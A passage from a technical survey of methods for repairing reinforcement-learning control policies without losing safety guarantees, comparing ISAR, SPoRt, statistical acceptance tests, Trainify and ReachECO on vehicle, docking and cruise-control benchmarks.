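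The barrier alone doesn't prevent regressions, because it is an average. In one experiment, the algorithm begins with 141 protected regions and so has 14,100 protected samples. If one of them fails, the average drops by only about 0.07, and a slightly larger gain in the failing region would outweigh that. ISAR therefore also rejects any new weights that make even one protected sample fail.

To search for better weights, ISAR uses simulated annealing. It adds a little random noise to every weight, computes E again and, subject to the strict check, accepts or rejects the new weights by the same kind of rule as TGPO's search for schedules. Here a drop of d in E has an acceptance probability of e^(−d/τ), and the temperature τ starts at 1 and shrinks by 5% per iteration. A drop of 0.5 thus has a 61% chance of acceptance at the start and about 0.15% after 50 iterations. (The acceptance formula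 in the paper has the wrong sign, and as printed would give probabilities above 1.)

After up to 100 iterations, ISAR simulates the remaining failing regions again with the new weights. Any region with no failing samples joins the protected group, so later repairs can't undo the earlier ones on those samples. ISAR then moves on to the next region. Once it has finished, it must run the verifier on every region again, because the search checks only samples. A verified region could keep all 100 successful samples and still fail verification, though Lu and colleagues never saw this happen.

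### What protection cost in two experiments

The first test system was a simulated underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds. Its starting distances and headings were divided into 2,000 regions. The second was Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must reverse to gain momentum before it can climb a hill, all within 110 seconds. Its starting positions and speeds were divided into 900 regions. Each system's policy came from reinforcement learning and already succeeded from about half of the regions. The table also includes a version of ISAR without the barrier or the strict check.

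| System and method | Verified / unresolved / failing | Failing regions repaired | Proofs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, before | 141 / 963 / 896 | – | – |
| Vehicle, unprotected | 132 / 1,702 / 166 | 730 (81.4%) | 9 |
| Vehicle, ISAR | 173 / 1,661 / 166 | 730 (81.4%) | 0 |
| Mountain Car, before | 366 / 11 / 523 | – | – |
| Mountain Car, unprotected | 485 / 52 / 363 | 189 (36.1%) | 29 |
| Mountain Car, ISAR | 469 / 21 / 410 | 123 (23.5%) | 0 |

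Protection did not reduce the number of repairs for the vehicle, but it reduced them from 189 to 123 for Mountain Car. The unprotected Mountain Car policy has better totals, with fewer failing regions and more verified ones, but it also lost 29 proofs, which show up only in a region-by-region comparison.

A region can lose its safety proof without starting to fail. The unprotected vehicle repair fixed 730 of 896 failing regions and left 166, so no new region produced a failing run. The nine regions that lost their proofs still passed every simulation. Losing a proof still matters if a safety case depends on it.

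ISAR also protects less than its name suggests. Only 141 of the vehicle's 1,104 apparently good regions had a proof at the start, so the other 963 were unprotected. None of those 963 began to fail, but some unprotected regions may have done so in Mountain Car. Repairing 123 of its 523 failing regions should have left 400, yet the table lists 410. The extra 10 can't be verified regions, so they must have come from the 11 unresolved ones, unless the table contains an error. It may, since the later journal article reports that all the sampled states that had succeeded still did. Protecting samples from unresolved regions too would be a simple extension, but it would leave the search less room to change the policy.

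Lu and colleagues also tried gradient ascent in place of simulated annealing. It repaired nothing in either system because every proposed step made at least one protected sample fail. Simulated annealing took 26 minutes for the vehicle and 6 minutes for Mountain Car, compared with less than half a minute without protection.

Verification took far longer. At the average times per region in the journal article, one pass over all regions takes about 200 hours of processor time for the vehicle and 490 for Mountain Car, and ISAR needs two passes. The number of regions also grows quickly with the number of starting variables. Both experiments varied two, but six variables with ten intervals each would produce a million regions. In the worst case, search time grows with the square of the number of regions, so this method suits small systems.

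### Comparison with retraining, imitation and shielding

The journal article *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2025) compares ISAR with other repair methods on the same two policies. One baseline continued training with STL robustness as the reward, using the STLGym wrapper. Another used the flag method of Venkataraman and colleagues, which adds an input that records the agent's progress. The researchers ran both baselines with each of PPO, SAC and A2C (a simpler policy-gradient method). Two supervised baselines imitated successful runs from an optimiser that plans with a model of the system. The table gives the percentage of failing regions that each method repaired.

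| Method | Vehicle | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|
| ISAR | 81.4 | 23.5 |
| STLGym with PPO | 69.5 | 6.5 |
| STLGym with A2C | 81.3 | 11.1 |
| STLGym with SAC | almost no change | 23.9 |
| Flags with PPO | 80.2 | 6.5 |
| Flags with A2C | 70.5 | 11.5 |
| Flags with SAC | almost no change | 27.3 |
| Imitation, last layer only | fewer than ISAR | 4.8 |
| Imitation, all layers | fewer than ISAR | 6.7 |

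These results are useful evidence about refinement because every method started from a policy that already complied in many regions. Reinforcement learning repaired nearly as many regions as ISAR on the vehicle and slightly more on Mountain Car, but it caused much worse regressions. On Mountain Car, SAC lost 89.1% of the verified regions. With the STLGym reward, it repaired about 125 regions and lost the proofs for about 326.

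On the vehicle, PPO and A2C lost proofs in the corner of the starting set farthest from the failures. All their training episodes began at failing starting states, so the agents had no practice in that corner. This is the forgetting that Wołczyk and colleagues described, and mixing in ordinary starting states might have prevented some of it. None of the reinforcement learning baselines included such a mix or a penalty for leaving the old policy, so the comparison shows the danger of retraining without these protections but doesn't show how well retraining can work with them.

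Lu and colleagues also handicapped the flag method by giving the new input random weights, which disturbs the old policy before training starts. They removed the input after training, so they tested a different network from the one they had trained. Even so, with PPO and A2C the method greatly increased the number of verified regions on the vehicle.

The supervised baselines lost no proofs on the vehicle but about 90% of them on Mountain Car. They had very little training data there, because the planner found a successful run from only 2 of 8,173 failing states. The all-layers baseline is meant to represent the minimal-deviation repair of Zhou and colleagues. Lu and colleagues describe its aim as a small change in weights, whereas Zhou and colleagues minimised the change in actions along recorded runs. The result may therefore be weak evidence about the original method.

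A shield can cause regressions too, since it changes what the agent does. The one in this comparison predicted whether the policy was about to fail and, if so, let the planner take over. On the vehicle, it corrected 26.6% of the failing starting states but caused 4.9% of the successful ones to fail, because its predictions were inaccurate over long runs. On Mountain Car, it corrected 3.1% and wrongly intervened on 41.8%. The Mountain Car figures are hard to trust, however, because they include only 827 successful states among 9,000 samples, when the verified regions alone should supply 3,660.

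### SPoRt: a limit on action probabilities

ISAR needs a verifier and a model of the system. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) obtains a guarantee without either by limiting how much more probable retraining can make any action.

The probability of a run is a product. It contains the probability of the starting state, of every action, and of every state that follows. Retraining changes only the action probabilities. If no action in any state becomes more than α times as probable as before, each of the T action factors in a run of T steps grows at most α-fold. The whole run is then at most α^T times as likely. Adding up all the runs that violate the specification gives

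new violation rate ≤ α^T · old violation rate.

This agrees with the theorem in the paper, which also lets α vary between steps and covers changes in the starting conditions or the system. Cloete and colleagues prove it by bounding the probability that a run passes through any given sequence of state regions, then summing over the sequences that violate the specification. If the actions stay close, the visited states change by a limited amount, and therefore so does the rate of bad verdicts.

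The limit on the new policy's violation probability grows exponentially with the length of the run. Suppose the old policy violates its specification on 0.1% of runs and each run has T = 100 steps. With α = 1.02, α^T is about 7.2, so the new policy violates the specification on at most about 0.7% of runs. With α = 1.1, α^T is about 13,800 and the limit is 13.8, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. In this example, the limit is uninformative once α reaches about 1.07, where it equals 1.

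When repairing a policy, some corrections require a much larger α than others. Suppose the old policy picks a bad action 1% of the time in some state. Removing that action raises the probabilities of the others by a factor of 1/0.99, so an α of about 1.01 is enough. If the correct action is the one with a 1% probability, making it the usual choice requires an α of nearly 100. The limit also depends on where the policies differ. If they differ only in states that a run visits at most five times in total, the factor is α⁵ instead of α^T. With α = 1.1, the limit in the example would then be 0.16%.

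The guarantee only limits how much retraining can increase the violation rate. Because probabilities must sum to one, α is at least 1, so the limit is never below the old violation rate. The engineer still needs tests or a proof to show that the repair reduced violations.

### Projected PPO and the measured trade-off

Cloete and colleagues enforce the limit by keeping two versions of the new policy. Training updates an unrestricted version. Before each action, a small optimisation finds the closest distribution that respects α. The agent always acts on this projected version, so the limit also holds during training.

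For continuous actions with a normal distribution, the projected policy must have a smaller standard deviation than the old one, because otherwise the ratio would grow without limit for extreme actions. With one action variable and α = 1.02, the mean can move by only about 0.02 standard deviations, so a more random old policy can change more. A deterministic policy cannot change at all, because any new action would have had probability zero before.

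Their training algorithm, Projected PPO, differs from ordinary PPO by clipping the ratio between the unrestricted policy and the projected policy that collected the data. This keeps the two policies close. The clipping starts afresh with each batch, while the projection is always relative to the original policy. The algorithm also warms up the critic on the new reward before updating the policy.

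The experiment used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal in time without touching a hazard. The old policy did this reliably, and the new reward favoured speed. Unlike a repair, this retraining started from a safe policy and put its safety at risk. Cloete and colleagues kept T small by making the robot choose actions a tenth as often and cutting the maximum run length from 100 steps to 21. From about 10,000 runs, they established with very high confidence that the old policy's violation rate was at most 0.9%.

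| α | Limit from the theorem | Upper bound from 1,000 test runs | Average steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (old policy) | 0.9% | about 2.5% | 14.0 |
| 1.12 | 10% | about 2.5% | 13.7 |
| 100 | none | about 2.5% | 12.0 |

The upper bound from the test runs exceeds 0.9% even for the old policy because 1,000 runs provide less evidence than 10,000. If the researchers used the same confidence level for both, even a policy with no failures in 1,000 runs would have a bound of 1.6%.

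The theorem's limit on violations is very loose. It allowed violations to rise about elevenfold in exchange for a 2% shorter route. The limit reached 100% at α ≈ 1.25, and most of the gain in speed came at larger values of α, where the theorem guarantees nothing. The tests showed no such rise in violations, even at α = 100.

Cloete and colleagues also projected a fast policy that had been trained without regard for the hazard. At α = 100, the projected policy took only 11.3 steps, but its average path crossed the hazard and its violation rate rose substantially. Training with the projection in place evidently helps, because the agent learns what works under the restriction. This benefit is separate from the guarantee and is the only one that remains at large α.

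### Accepting an update only after a statistical test

Another approach tests each candidate policy before using it, without limiting the size of the change. In *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Berducci and Grosu (2022) assign a cost of 1 to a safety violation, slightly discounted over time. They estimate the candidate's average cost from the old policy's recorded runs, without running the candidate in the real environment.

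The estimate multiplies the cost of each recorded run by the product of the ratios of new to old action probabilities, so a run that the candidate would produce twice as often counts double. This is the same product that SPoRt limits. A t-test then gives an upper confidence bound on the average. The algorithm accepts the candidate only if this bound is no higher than the old policy's estimated cost, and otherwise keeps the old policy.

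Suppose the old policy's cost is 0.05 and the candidate's estimated cost is 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between runs. With 1,000 runs, the 95% upper bound on the candidate's cost is about 0.04, so the candidate passes. With 100 runs, the bound is about 0.063, so the candidate fails.

Long runs make the estimate unreliable. If the ratio at each step is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2, then after 100 steps a few runs have very large weights and most have almost none, so 1,000 recorded runs carry about as much information as 20 equally weighted ones. The test then rejects nearly every candidate that is not very close to the old policy.

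Rare violations cause a more dangerous error. If the old policy fails once in 10,000 runs, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 recorded runs contain no failure. When they contain none, every estimated cost is zero, and so are the average, the standard deviation and the upper bound. The candidate then passes even if it fails far more often than the old policy. Berducci and Grosu assume that the averages follow a normal distribution, which is reasonable for large samples but not for this one. The method Cloete and colleagues use for their old policy doesn't have this problem, because its bound is above zero even after 1,000 runs with no failures.

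The stated confidence is also too high because the proof assumes a single test, while the algorithm may test many candidates on the same data and accept the first that passes. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false pass would be 64%. Tests on the same data are not independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

Even a perfect version of this test would accept the lander from the start of this section, whose average failure rate fell from 20% to 15% while 10 regions broke. Berducci and Grosu allow several cost functions and require the candidate to pass on each, so an engineer could define one for every starting region. With 100 regions and an overall error rate of 5%, each test would need 99.95% confidence, and each region would need enough recorded runs of its own.

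### Learning inside a verified action range

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, Krasowski, Akella and colleagues limit the actions themselves. They start with a controller that satisfies its STL specification and add random offsets to its actions. If every test run is safe, they widen the range of offsets and test again, and they keep the widest range that passes. An agent then learns which offset to choose in each situation. Its reward covers only performance, because the range is supposed to ensure safety. Finally, they test the learned agent in the same way.

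The final test is necessary because the agent doesn't choose its offsets at random. Suppose each offset can be up to 0.01 in either direction and the effects add up over 100 steps. Random offsets mostly cancel and typically sum to about 0.06, while always choosing the maximum gives a sum of 1. In the experiment, the agent learned to choose offsets close to the edge of the range, so the random test is weak evidence of the worst it could do within that range.

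Both tests use 50 simulated runs from random starting states. If none violates the specification, we can be 92.3% confident that at least 95% of all runs comply, since a policy that complied on only 95% would pass all 50 with probability 0.95⁵⁰ = 7.7%. This is a modest guarantee, and showing 99.9% compliance with the same confidence would take about 2,600 runs without a failure.

Krasowski and colleagues tested the method on a wheeled robot that had to reach a goal and turn away in a prescribed direction whenever a collision threatened. The agent could change the speed by at most 0.002 metres per second and the turning rate by at most 0.01 radians per second. It passed the final test, and the researchers also ran it on real robots. The average score over 200 runs rose from 0.76 to 0.78, a difference smaller than its standard error if the runs were independent. The score is −1 for any violation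 and otherwise measures progress towards the goal, so a real increase would mean that the robot was slightly faster, not that it had a wider safety margin.

A range this narrow leaves little room to improve the policy and even less to repair it. If the correct action lies outside the range, the agent can't learn it. This method also uses the same range in every state, which suits a controller that is safe everywhere. A partly compliant policy would need a narrow range in states where it already succeeds and a wide one in states just before it fails. The engineer would have to find those failures first, and the final test would have to check the states where the policy already succeeded separately to catch regressions.

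## Editing failing decisions and certifying the result

Most of the methods above repair a policy by changing its weights, but ReachECO, the method of Kresse and colleagues, edits individual decisions. When a controller fails a safety proof, ReachECO uses the failed proof to find the decisions responsible, replaces them and runs the proof again. It leaves the controller's other decisions unchanged. The method requires a type of proof that covers a whole run of the policy, and a controller simple enough for such a proof to succeed.

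### Following sets of states

Closed-loop reachability analysis follows a whole set of states rather than the single run that a simulation follows. The verifier starts with every permitted starting state, computes which actions the policy would take, and then computes all the states the system could reach by the next decision. It repeats this from the new set. If neither these sets nor the motion between decisions includes an unsafe state, every run from the starting set is safe over the period analyzed. If the set at one step lies inside the set at the step before, the system can't reach any new states, and the proof holds for all time.

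Suppose a car is approaching a slower one, and its controller makes a decision every 0.1 seconds based on the gap and the closing speed. The gap is between 20 and 21 metres, the closing speed is between 10 and 11 metres per second, and the car doesn't brake. One step later, the gap is between 18.9 and 20 metres. Verifiers often store the set of reachable states as a box, with one interval per variable, and this box includes a gap of 18.9 metres at a closing speed of 10 metres per second. No run can reach that state, because at that speed the gap shrinks by only 1 metre in one step, which leaves at least 19 metres.

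The box is an over-approximation that contains every reachable state and some unreachable ones. A successful proof is therefore sound, but a failed one is inconclusive. The unreachable states also carry over into the next step, where the over-approximation usually grows.

Neural networks make the verifier's error grow faster. A network can output a range of actions over a box of states, and the verifier has to bound that range too. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two state variables. Between the third and fourth steps, the verifier's error margin for the network's output grew from ±0.98 to ±4.47, while the margin for the system's motion grew only from ±0.17 to ±0.46.

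To fix this, they change the controller before training. An extra first layer replaces each measurement with the interval it falls into, which divides the state space into cells. The network receives the same input for every state in a cell, so it outputs the same action for all of them, and the verifier only has to look up that one action, whatever the network's size and structure. The drawback is a coarser policy. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested an earlier version of the idea in *Learning on Abstract Domains* and found that finer cells improved performance but made verification require more computation.

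### Why the faulty decision may come before the crash

The cruise-control system that Kresse and colleagues use can brake at up to 100 m/s². At a closing speed of v m/s, it needs v²/200 metres to stop closing the gap, which is 8 metres at 40 m/s. The table shows two cars that each start with a gap of 9 metres. One coasts for one step and then brakes as hard as it can, and the other brakes at once.

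| Time (s) | Coasts first: gap (m), speed (m/s) | Brakes at once: gap (m), speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9, 40 | 9, 40 |
| 0.1 | 5, 40 | 5.5, 30 |
| 0.2 | 1.5, 30 | 3, 20 |
| 0.3 | Collision | 1.5, 10 |
| 0.4 | – | 1, 0 |

The first car crashes during its third step, even though its second and third decisions are the best available. After 0.1 seconds it has 5 metres left and needs 8, so it is already in the losing set. Only correcting the first decision would help, but nothing unsafe happens until two steps later.

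A repair that checks only one step ahead can miss this. At 0.1 seconds, it would accept braking as a fix because braking keeps the gap positive for another step. Checking one step ahead is enough if the losing set is known, because the repair can then reject any action that leads into it. A formula gives the losing set exactly for this car, but no such formula is known for most systems, so a repair has to trace each failure back to a decision that could still have prevented it.

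### Trainify: check, split the cells, train again

An earlier approach, *Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022), corrects the policy through training. It starts with large cells and trains a policy on them with an ordinary algorithm such as DQN or DDPG. It then builds a graph of the cells, with an arrow from each cell to every cell the system might enter next. A model checker, a program that checks whether such graphs meet logical requirements, looks for violations. The requirements can include goals such as "eventually reach the hilltop" as well as safety rules.

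In one of the paper's examples, a cell of the mountain-car task covers positions from 0 to 0.2 and velocities from 0 to 0.02. With a push of 0.001 to the right, the car's next position is between 0 and 0.22 and its next velocity is between −0.0015 and 0.019. (The paper gives −0.0035 to 0.0165 for the velocity, which doesn't match its own formula.) The program draws an arrow from this cell to every cell that overlaps this range of positions and velocities.

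If the check fails, the model checker returns the cells where the requirement doesn't hold. The program halves these cells only along the variables that the requirement mentions, since halving a cell along six variables would turn it into 64. Training then resumes. Some of the failures may be false alarms caused by the over-approximation. Jin and colleagues don't try to identify these and accept the extra rounds.

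Trainify counts as refinement only if the network keeps its weights between rounds. Jin and colleagues write that they "resume to train" on the smaller cells, and Zhang, one of the colleagues, writes in a later summary, *Abstraction-Based Training and Verification of Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*, that they "continue to train". Both phrases suggest that the network keeps its weights, though neither text states this outright. The design allows it because the network's inputs are the lower and upper ends of each interval, so splitting a cell changes the input values but not the number of inputs. Jin and colleagues did not compare this with starting again from random weights, so nobody knows how much the earlier rounds help.

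Trainify's final controllers passed all 16 checks, which covered six control tasks and networks of different sizes. For controllers trained in the ordinary way, the verifier Verisig 2.0 proved 8 of the 16. It could not check six because it didn't support their requirements, and it was inconclusive on the other two, where simulation found real violations. Rewards were nearly the same for both kinds of controller. The comparison gives Trainify an advantage, because its controllers went back to training after every failed check and the others didn't.

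Each round of training can still change the action in every cell, including cells that caused no problems. Jin and colleagues warn that tuning a network's weights can affect its properties unpredictably, yet their loop retunes the weights after each failed check. They also don't prove that the loop ends. In *Reinfier and Reintrainer*, Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024) describe existing training of this kind as inefficient and say it falls short both in reward and in meeting the requirements.

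### How ReachECO repairs a controller

ReachECO also needs a controller with cells, but does no training itself. Kresse and colleagues use differentiable weightless controllers, which learn by gradient descent like neural networks but end up as digital circuits of small lookup tables. The circuit compares each measurement with a list of thresholds. In cruise control, 81 thresholds for the gap and 81 for the speed create 82 × 82 = 6,724 cells, each with one action. "ECO" stands for engineering change order, chip designers' term for a small correction to a finished circuit.

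The repair proceeds as follows:

1. **Forward analysis.** The program pushes boxes of states through the controller and the equations of motion, one decision at a time. It splits boxes at cell boundaries, so that each box has a single action. For every box it checks that the motion up to the next decision is safe and that the result doesn't touch any state it already knows to be losing. At first, that list may contain only the unsafe states themselves.
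2. **Failing boxes.** When some boxes fail the check, the program stops and collects them.
3. **Safe continuations.** For each failing box it tries other actions. An action can lead to several new boxes, and each of those needs a safe action of its own for as many steps as the search requires. The program keeps all the continuations it finds, not just the first.
4. **Backtracking.** If a box has no safe continuation, the program moves to the box it came from and requires one more safe step. In the car example, the state at 0.2 seconds has no safe action, and the state at 0.1 seconds has no two safe steps. The state at the start has three, beginning with full braking. When every available action from a box leads entirely into losing states, the program adds the box to the losing set, so later searches can stop there.
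5. **Joint constraints.** Repairs for different failures can clash. One may require a left turn in some cell and another a right turn in the same cell, but each cell has only one action. A constraint solver therefore looks for one choice of actions that satisfies all the requirements and stays close to the original controller. If none exists, the program backtracks further and looks for earlier corrections.
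6. **Renewed proof.** Forward analysis resumes from the earliest step that the changes affect. The loop ends with a proof, or with the answer "unknown" if the search has gone back to the starting states without success.

Merging helps keep the number of boxes manageable. When several boxes fall into the same cell, the program replaces them with a single box that encloses them all, which adds unreachable states. If a merged box fails, the program recomputes that step with the boxes kept separate. Sometimes the failure disappears and no repair is needed.

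The repair is a patch, an extra circuit that runs beside the original. It checks whether the current state lies in an edited cell and adds a stored correction to the output if it does, or zero if it doesn't. Kresse and colleagues compare the patched controller to a shield that acts in only a few places. Unlike many shields, the patched controller does no safety calculations while the system runs and needs no backup controller, because the program has computed all the corrections beforehand.

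### What each guarantee requires

ReachECO has three formal guarantees, and each has its own conditions.

Soundness means that any controller the program returns is safe from every stated starting state for the time the proof covers. This requires the boxes to contain every motion the system could make, including motion between decisions. The program must also recompute every step that a later edit could have affected. The equations must describe the real system, which cannot be verified from the equations alone.

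The proof that the loop always terminates requires finitely many cells, candidate actions and time steps, and a constraint solver that finds a valid combination whenever one exists. Each new requirement rules out the controller that just failed, and there are only finitely many controllers, so the program eventually runs out of new ones to try. Boetius and colleagues had to leave the corresponding question open for ordinary neural networks. With 11 candidate actions plus the original one in each of 6,724 cells, the number of possible controllers has more than 7,000 digits, so the theorem gives no useful bound on running time.

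Completeness means that ReachECO finds a repair if one exists, but this holds only relative to the verifier. Some controller with the same cells and permitted actions must pass all the verifier's checks, and the search must try that controller's action in every box it reaches. An exhaustive search does this, but Kresse and colleagues call it "largely aspirational" because there can be too many actions. The answer "unknown" can therefore mean that no safe controller exists, that the cells are too large, that the boxes are too loose, or that the right action was not among the candidates.

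The repair is not guaranteed to be the smallest possible. Suppose editing cell A or cell B would fix one failure, and editing B or C would fix another. The smallest repair edits only B, but a program that handles the failures one at a time might edit A and C. With thousands of failures, finding the best combination is very hard. Kresse and colleagues cite a proof that minimal repair is NP-complete even in simple games on a finite graph, where a player must change as few moves as possible to be sure of reaching a goal. No known algorithm solves every problem of this kind in time that grows only polynomially with its size. ReachECO therefore spends at most 60 seconds looking for the closest valid combination and then uses the best one it has found.

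### Five cruise controllers

Kresse and colleagues trained five cruise controllers with PPO, using different random seeds. In 1,000 test runs of each controller, between 12% and 33% ended in a collision. The starting set for the repair contained approaching cars with gaps of up to 100 metres and covered about 96% of the region from which a collision can still be avoided. ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for all time.

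With the version of ReachECO that knew the losing set, the average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. Nearly all of this gain appears to come from eliminating collisions, each of which carried a 2,000-point penalty. The first controller originally averaged 2,440 and collided on 25.6% of runs. If a run with a collision scored about −2,000, the other runs must have averaged about 3,970. After the repair, the average over all runs was 3,943. The same calculation gives a similar match for the other four controllers, so the repair left the reward on runs without collisions almost unchanged.

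Some baselines in the comparison repaired the same circuits, and others repaired conventional ReLU networks, whose units output either zero or a linear function of their input. "States changed" is the share of states in which the repaired controller's output differs from the old output by more than a millionth, on an action scale from −1 to 1.

| Method | Controller | Losing set known? | Certified? | States changed (%) | Average change in action | Time (s) |
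|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Circuit | Yes | Yes | 8.2 | 0.036 | 2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Circuit | Yes | Yes | 96.9 | 0.324 | 25 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | ReLU | Yes | Yes | 47.8 | 0.036 | 1,760 |
| REASSURE patch | ReLU | Yes | Not checked | 1.2 | 0.003 | 88 |
| ReachECO | Circuit | No | Yes | 12.6 | 0.057 | 19 |
| STLGym fine-tuning | ReLU | No | No | 41.4 | 0.151 | 47 |

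Supervised fine-tuning trained the controller to brake fully in the states where verification had failed and to repeat its old actions in 100,000 safe ones. Fine-tuning and verification alternated until the proof succeeded. The case for editing single decisions is clear on the circuits, where fine-tuning changed the action almost everywhere and by a large amount, even though half of each training batch consisted of old actions.

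It is weaker for the ReLU networks. Fine-tuning changed 47.8% of their outputs, but the average change was 0.036, the same as for ReachECO. Fine-tuning made small changes in many states, while ReachECO made larger changes in fewer states. Some owners may not mind a small change in comfort, but only ReachECO leaves most decisions exactly as they were, so earlier test results for single decisions in the unchanged cells remain valid.

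REASSURE, an existing method that adds local patches to ReLU networks, made the smallest edit, changing 1.2% of outputs. The available verifier couldn't handle the patched network, so nobody knows whether the repair was complete. REASSURE also had an easier task, because the single network it repaired collided on 12.7% of runs before the repair, compared with an average of about 25% for the circuits.

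STLGym fine-tuning used 200,000 further steps, as many as the original training, with a reward based on the smallest gap so far. Five attempts from the same network gave unstable results, and some lost much of their original reward. Kresse and colleagues tested each attempt at ten points during training, from starting states close to the losing set. At every point, some runs still ended in a collision. This reward didn't produce a safe controller here, but the retraining was basic. It had no penalty for leaving the old policy and no term for the original reward, and only 10% of its episodes started near the losing set.

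Knowing the losing set mainly saves time. In a smaller test, with gaps of up to 30 metres, ReachECO took an average of 163 seconds without recording losing states, 29 seconds when it learned them along the way, 11 seconds with a partial list computed beforehand, and 3 seconds with the exact formula. With gaps of up to 100 metres, some failures required searches at least 11 steps deep. With 11 candidate actions, such a search has about 285 billion possible sequences, so the version without the losing set tried only one alternative, full braking. This shortcut depended on the designers specifying an emergency action in advance, and many systems have no obvious one.

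### Docking, and a car that passed 1,000 simulations

The second system was a spacecraft that had to dock without exceeding a speed limit. The limit falls as the spacecraft approaches, from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.2 near the dock. The spacecraft's state has four variables, and the verifier had to follow the boxes for more than 850 steps before all of them reached the dock. ReachECO took its candidate actions from a simple backup controller that approaches the dock slowly. Kresse and colleagues certified all three of their trained controllers. The table gives the share of safe runs before the repair, first for starts on a circle 130 metres from the dock and then for starts in the region that the proof covers.

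| Controller | Safe from the circle (%) | Safe from the certified region (%) | Cells edited | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 95.6 | 100 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 96.0 | 75.9 | 3,309 | 1.09 |

The third controller failed on about a quarter of runs from the certified region. Its repair edited less than 0.001% of all cells, and the controller's average reward rose slightly. That percentage understates the repair, since the grid has about 690 million cells and most runs never go near most of them. The patch nearly doubled the size of the hardware circuit. Still, a patch that ignored reachability and corrected every cell from which the craft might break the limit would have been an estimated at least 18 times as large.

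No entrant in a 2025 verification competition certified the full starting region of the original docking benchmark, which is smaller than the region used here. That makes the cell-based approach's result impressive, but the verifiers can't be compared directly because the competition used a conventional neural network.

The last system was a simulated car that had to steer past two obstacles. The original controller completed 1,000 runs without a failure, but the proof failed at the third step. ReachECO edited 39 of 40,000 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. Most of its searches went one step deep, and seven went three steps deep.

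Simulated runs almost never entered some of the edited cells. The original controller may have had a rare fault there, since 1,000 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or the boxes may have been too loose and the controller safe all along. Kresse and colleagues can't tell which, but it doesn't matter for certification. An owner who needs a proof may accept a few unnecessary edits to get it, but there is no evidence that this repair prevented any failures, which matters if the owner only wants fewer of them.

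### Small systems with known equations

These results cover systems with two or four state variables. A six-variable grid at the resolution of the docking grid would have about 18 trillion cells. The program examines only the cells that its boxes reach, but the number of boxes also tends to grow quickly with each added variable. Kresse and colleagues name larger systems as the most important open problem. Long runs are also difficult, because a correction may have to come many steps before the failure.

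The proofs also assume exact equations of motion, and none of the three experiments includes sensor noise or disturbances. In cruise control, the car ahead drives at a constant speed, so the proof doesn't cover what happens if it brakes. The assumed braking deceleration is about ten times the acceleration due to gravity. A car braking at 8 m/s² would need 56 metres to lose a closing speed of 30 m/s, instead of 4.5 metres. The method would work the same way with realistic brakes, but the losing set would be much larger and the searches deeper.

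The researchers derived their own bounds on each system's motion between decisions, initially with help from generative AI, and then checked the results themselves. An error in these bounds could invalidate a certificate without any visible sign, so an independent check would be worthwhile before relying on the certificate.

ReachECO doesn't work directly on an ordinary neural network. The policy would first have to be copied into a controller with cells, which would introduce some errors. None of the experiments did this, since all the repaired circuits were trained in that form from the start. The requirements were also simple, with unsafe states to avoid and sometimes a goal to reach. A rule such as "visit A before B" would need an extra variable to record progress, which makes the state space larger.

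Kresse and colleagues ran all the comparisons themselves and adapted several baselines to the task. They did not include ISAR, which also protects regions that already have a proof. Since ISAR works on conventional networks and ReachECO doesn't, a fair test would need a task on which both kinds of controller start out about equally safe.

The certificate covers only the stated starting states. The second docking controller needed no edits, yet 4.4% of its runs from the wider circle broke the speed limit, both before and after certification. A patch can also affect runs that start outside the certified region. Such a run may enter an edited cell in a state the verifier never checked, where the new action has not been proven better. An owner who expects such starts should test both controllers on them too.

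## When the specification has to change

The repairs described so far change only the policy. If the satisfaction rate stays too low after several rounds, the policy may need more or better training. But the specification may also give the learner too little guidance, or require something that no policy can achieve in the agent's real environment. Training longer wastes time if the requirement is impossible, but rewriting a requirement that the policy could have learned gives up desired behavior unnecessarily.

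### Finding the cause

Suppose a robot in a nine-room building must go from START to MID and then to GOAL without touching a wall, and it succeeds on 15% of runs. If the success rate is still rising when training stops, or differs widely between random seeds, the robot probably needs more training. A flat success rate is harder to interpret, because it can also mean that the policy is stuck on a mediocre route.

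For small problems, an exact calculation can show whether an agent has learned poorly or the task is impossible. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) pairs each state with the part of the formula that the run still has to fulfil, then works backwards from the last step to find the best achievable result. An agent that fails when the best policy would succeed on every run has learned poorly, but if the best policy would succeed on only 15% of runs, more training can't raise the success rate above that. The calculation requires a finite number of states and known transition probabilities. For a lander, an engineer would have to use a simplified model, and the answer would hold only for that model.

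When the specification gives too little guidance, some runs succeed and the failures tend to have something in common. Suppose the robot gets from START to MID on 95% of attempts but from MID to GOAL on only 16%. If nearly all the successes start from one side of MID and all the runs from the other side fail, "reach MID" is too vague, because it counts reaching either side as progress.

Bacchiani shows that removing a suspect clause and retraining can be a misleading test of that clause. In one example, an agent crossing a frozen lake must reach a goal, avoid holes, and visit a reset cell at some point after entering a cell called "act". A route that never enters "act" satisfies the formula with or without the reset clause, so it earns the full reward in both cases. If the two training runs produce different policies, the agent may just have found different, equally good routes. Even a higher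 success rate without the clause shows only that the task became easier to learn, not that the clause was impossible to satisfy.

A task can be possible even if an agent has never completed it. In a 100-room test in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, a learning algorithm called LSTS never completed the stages leading to three of the regions. With a more detailed specification, another algorithm, DiRL, completed the whole task at an estimated rate of about 60%.

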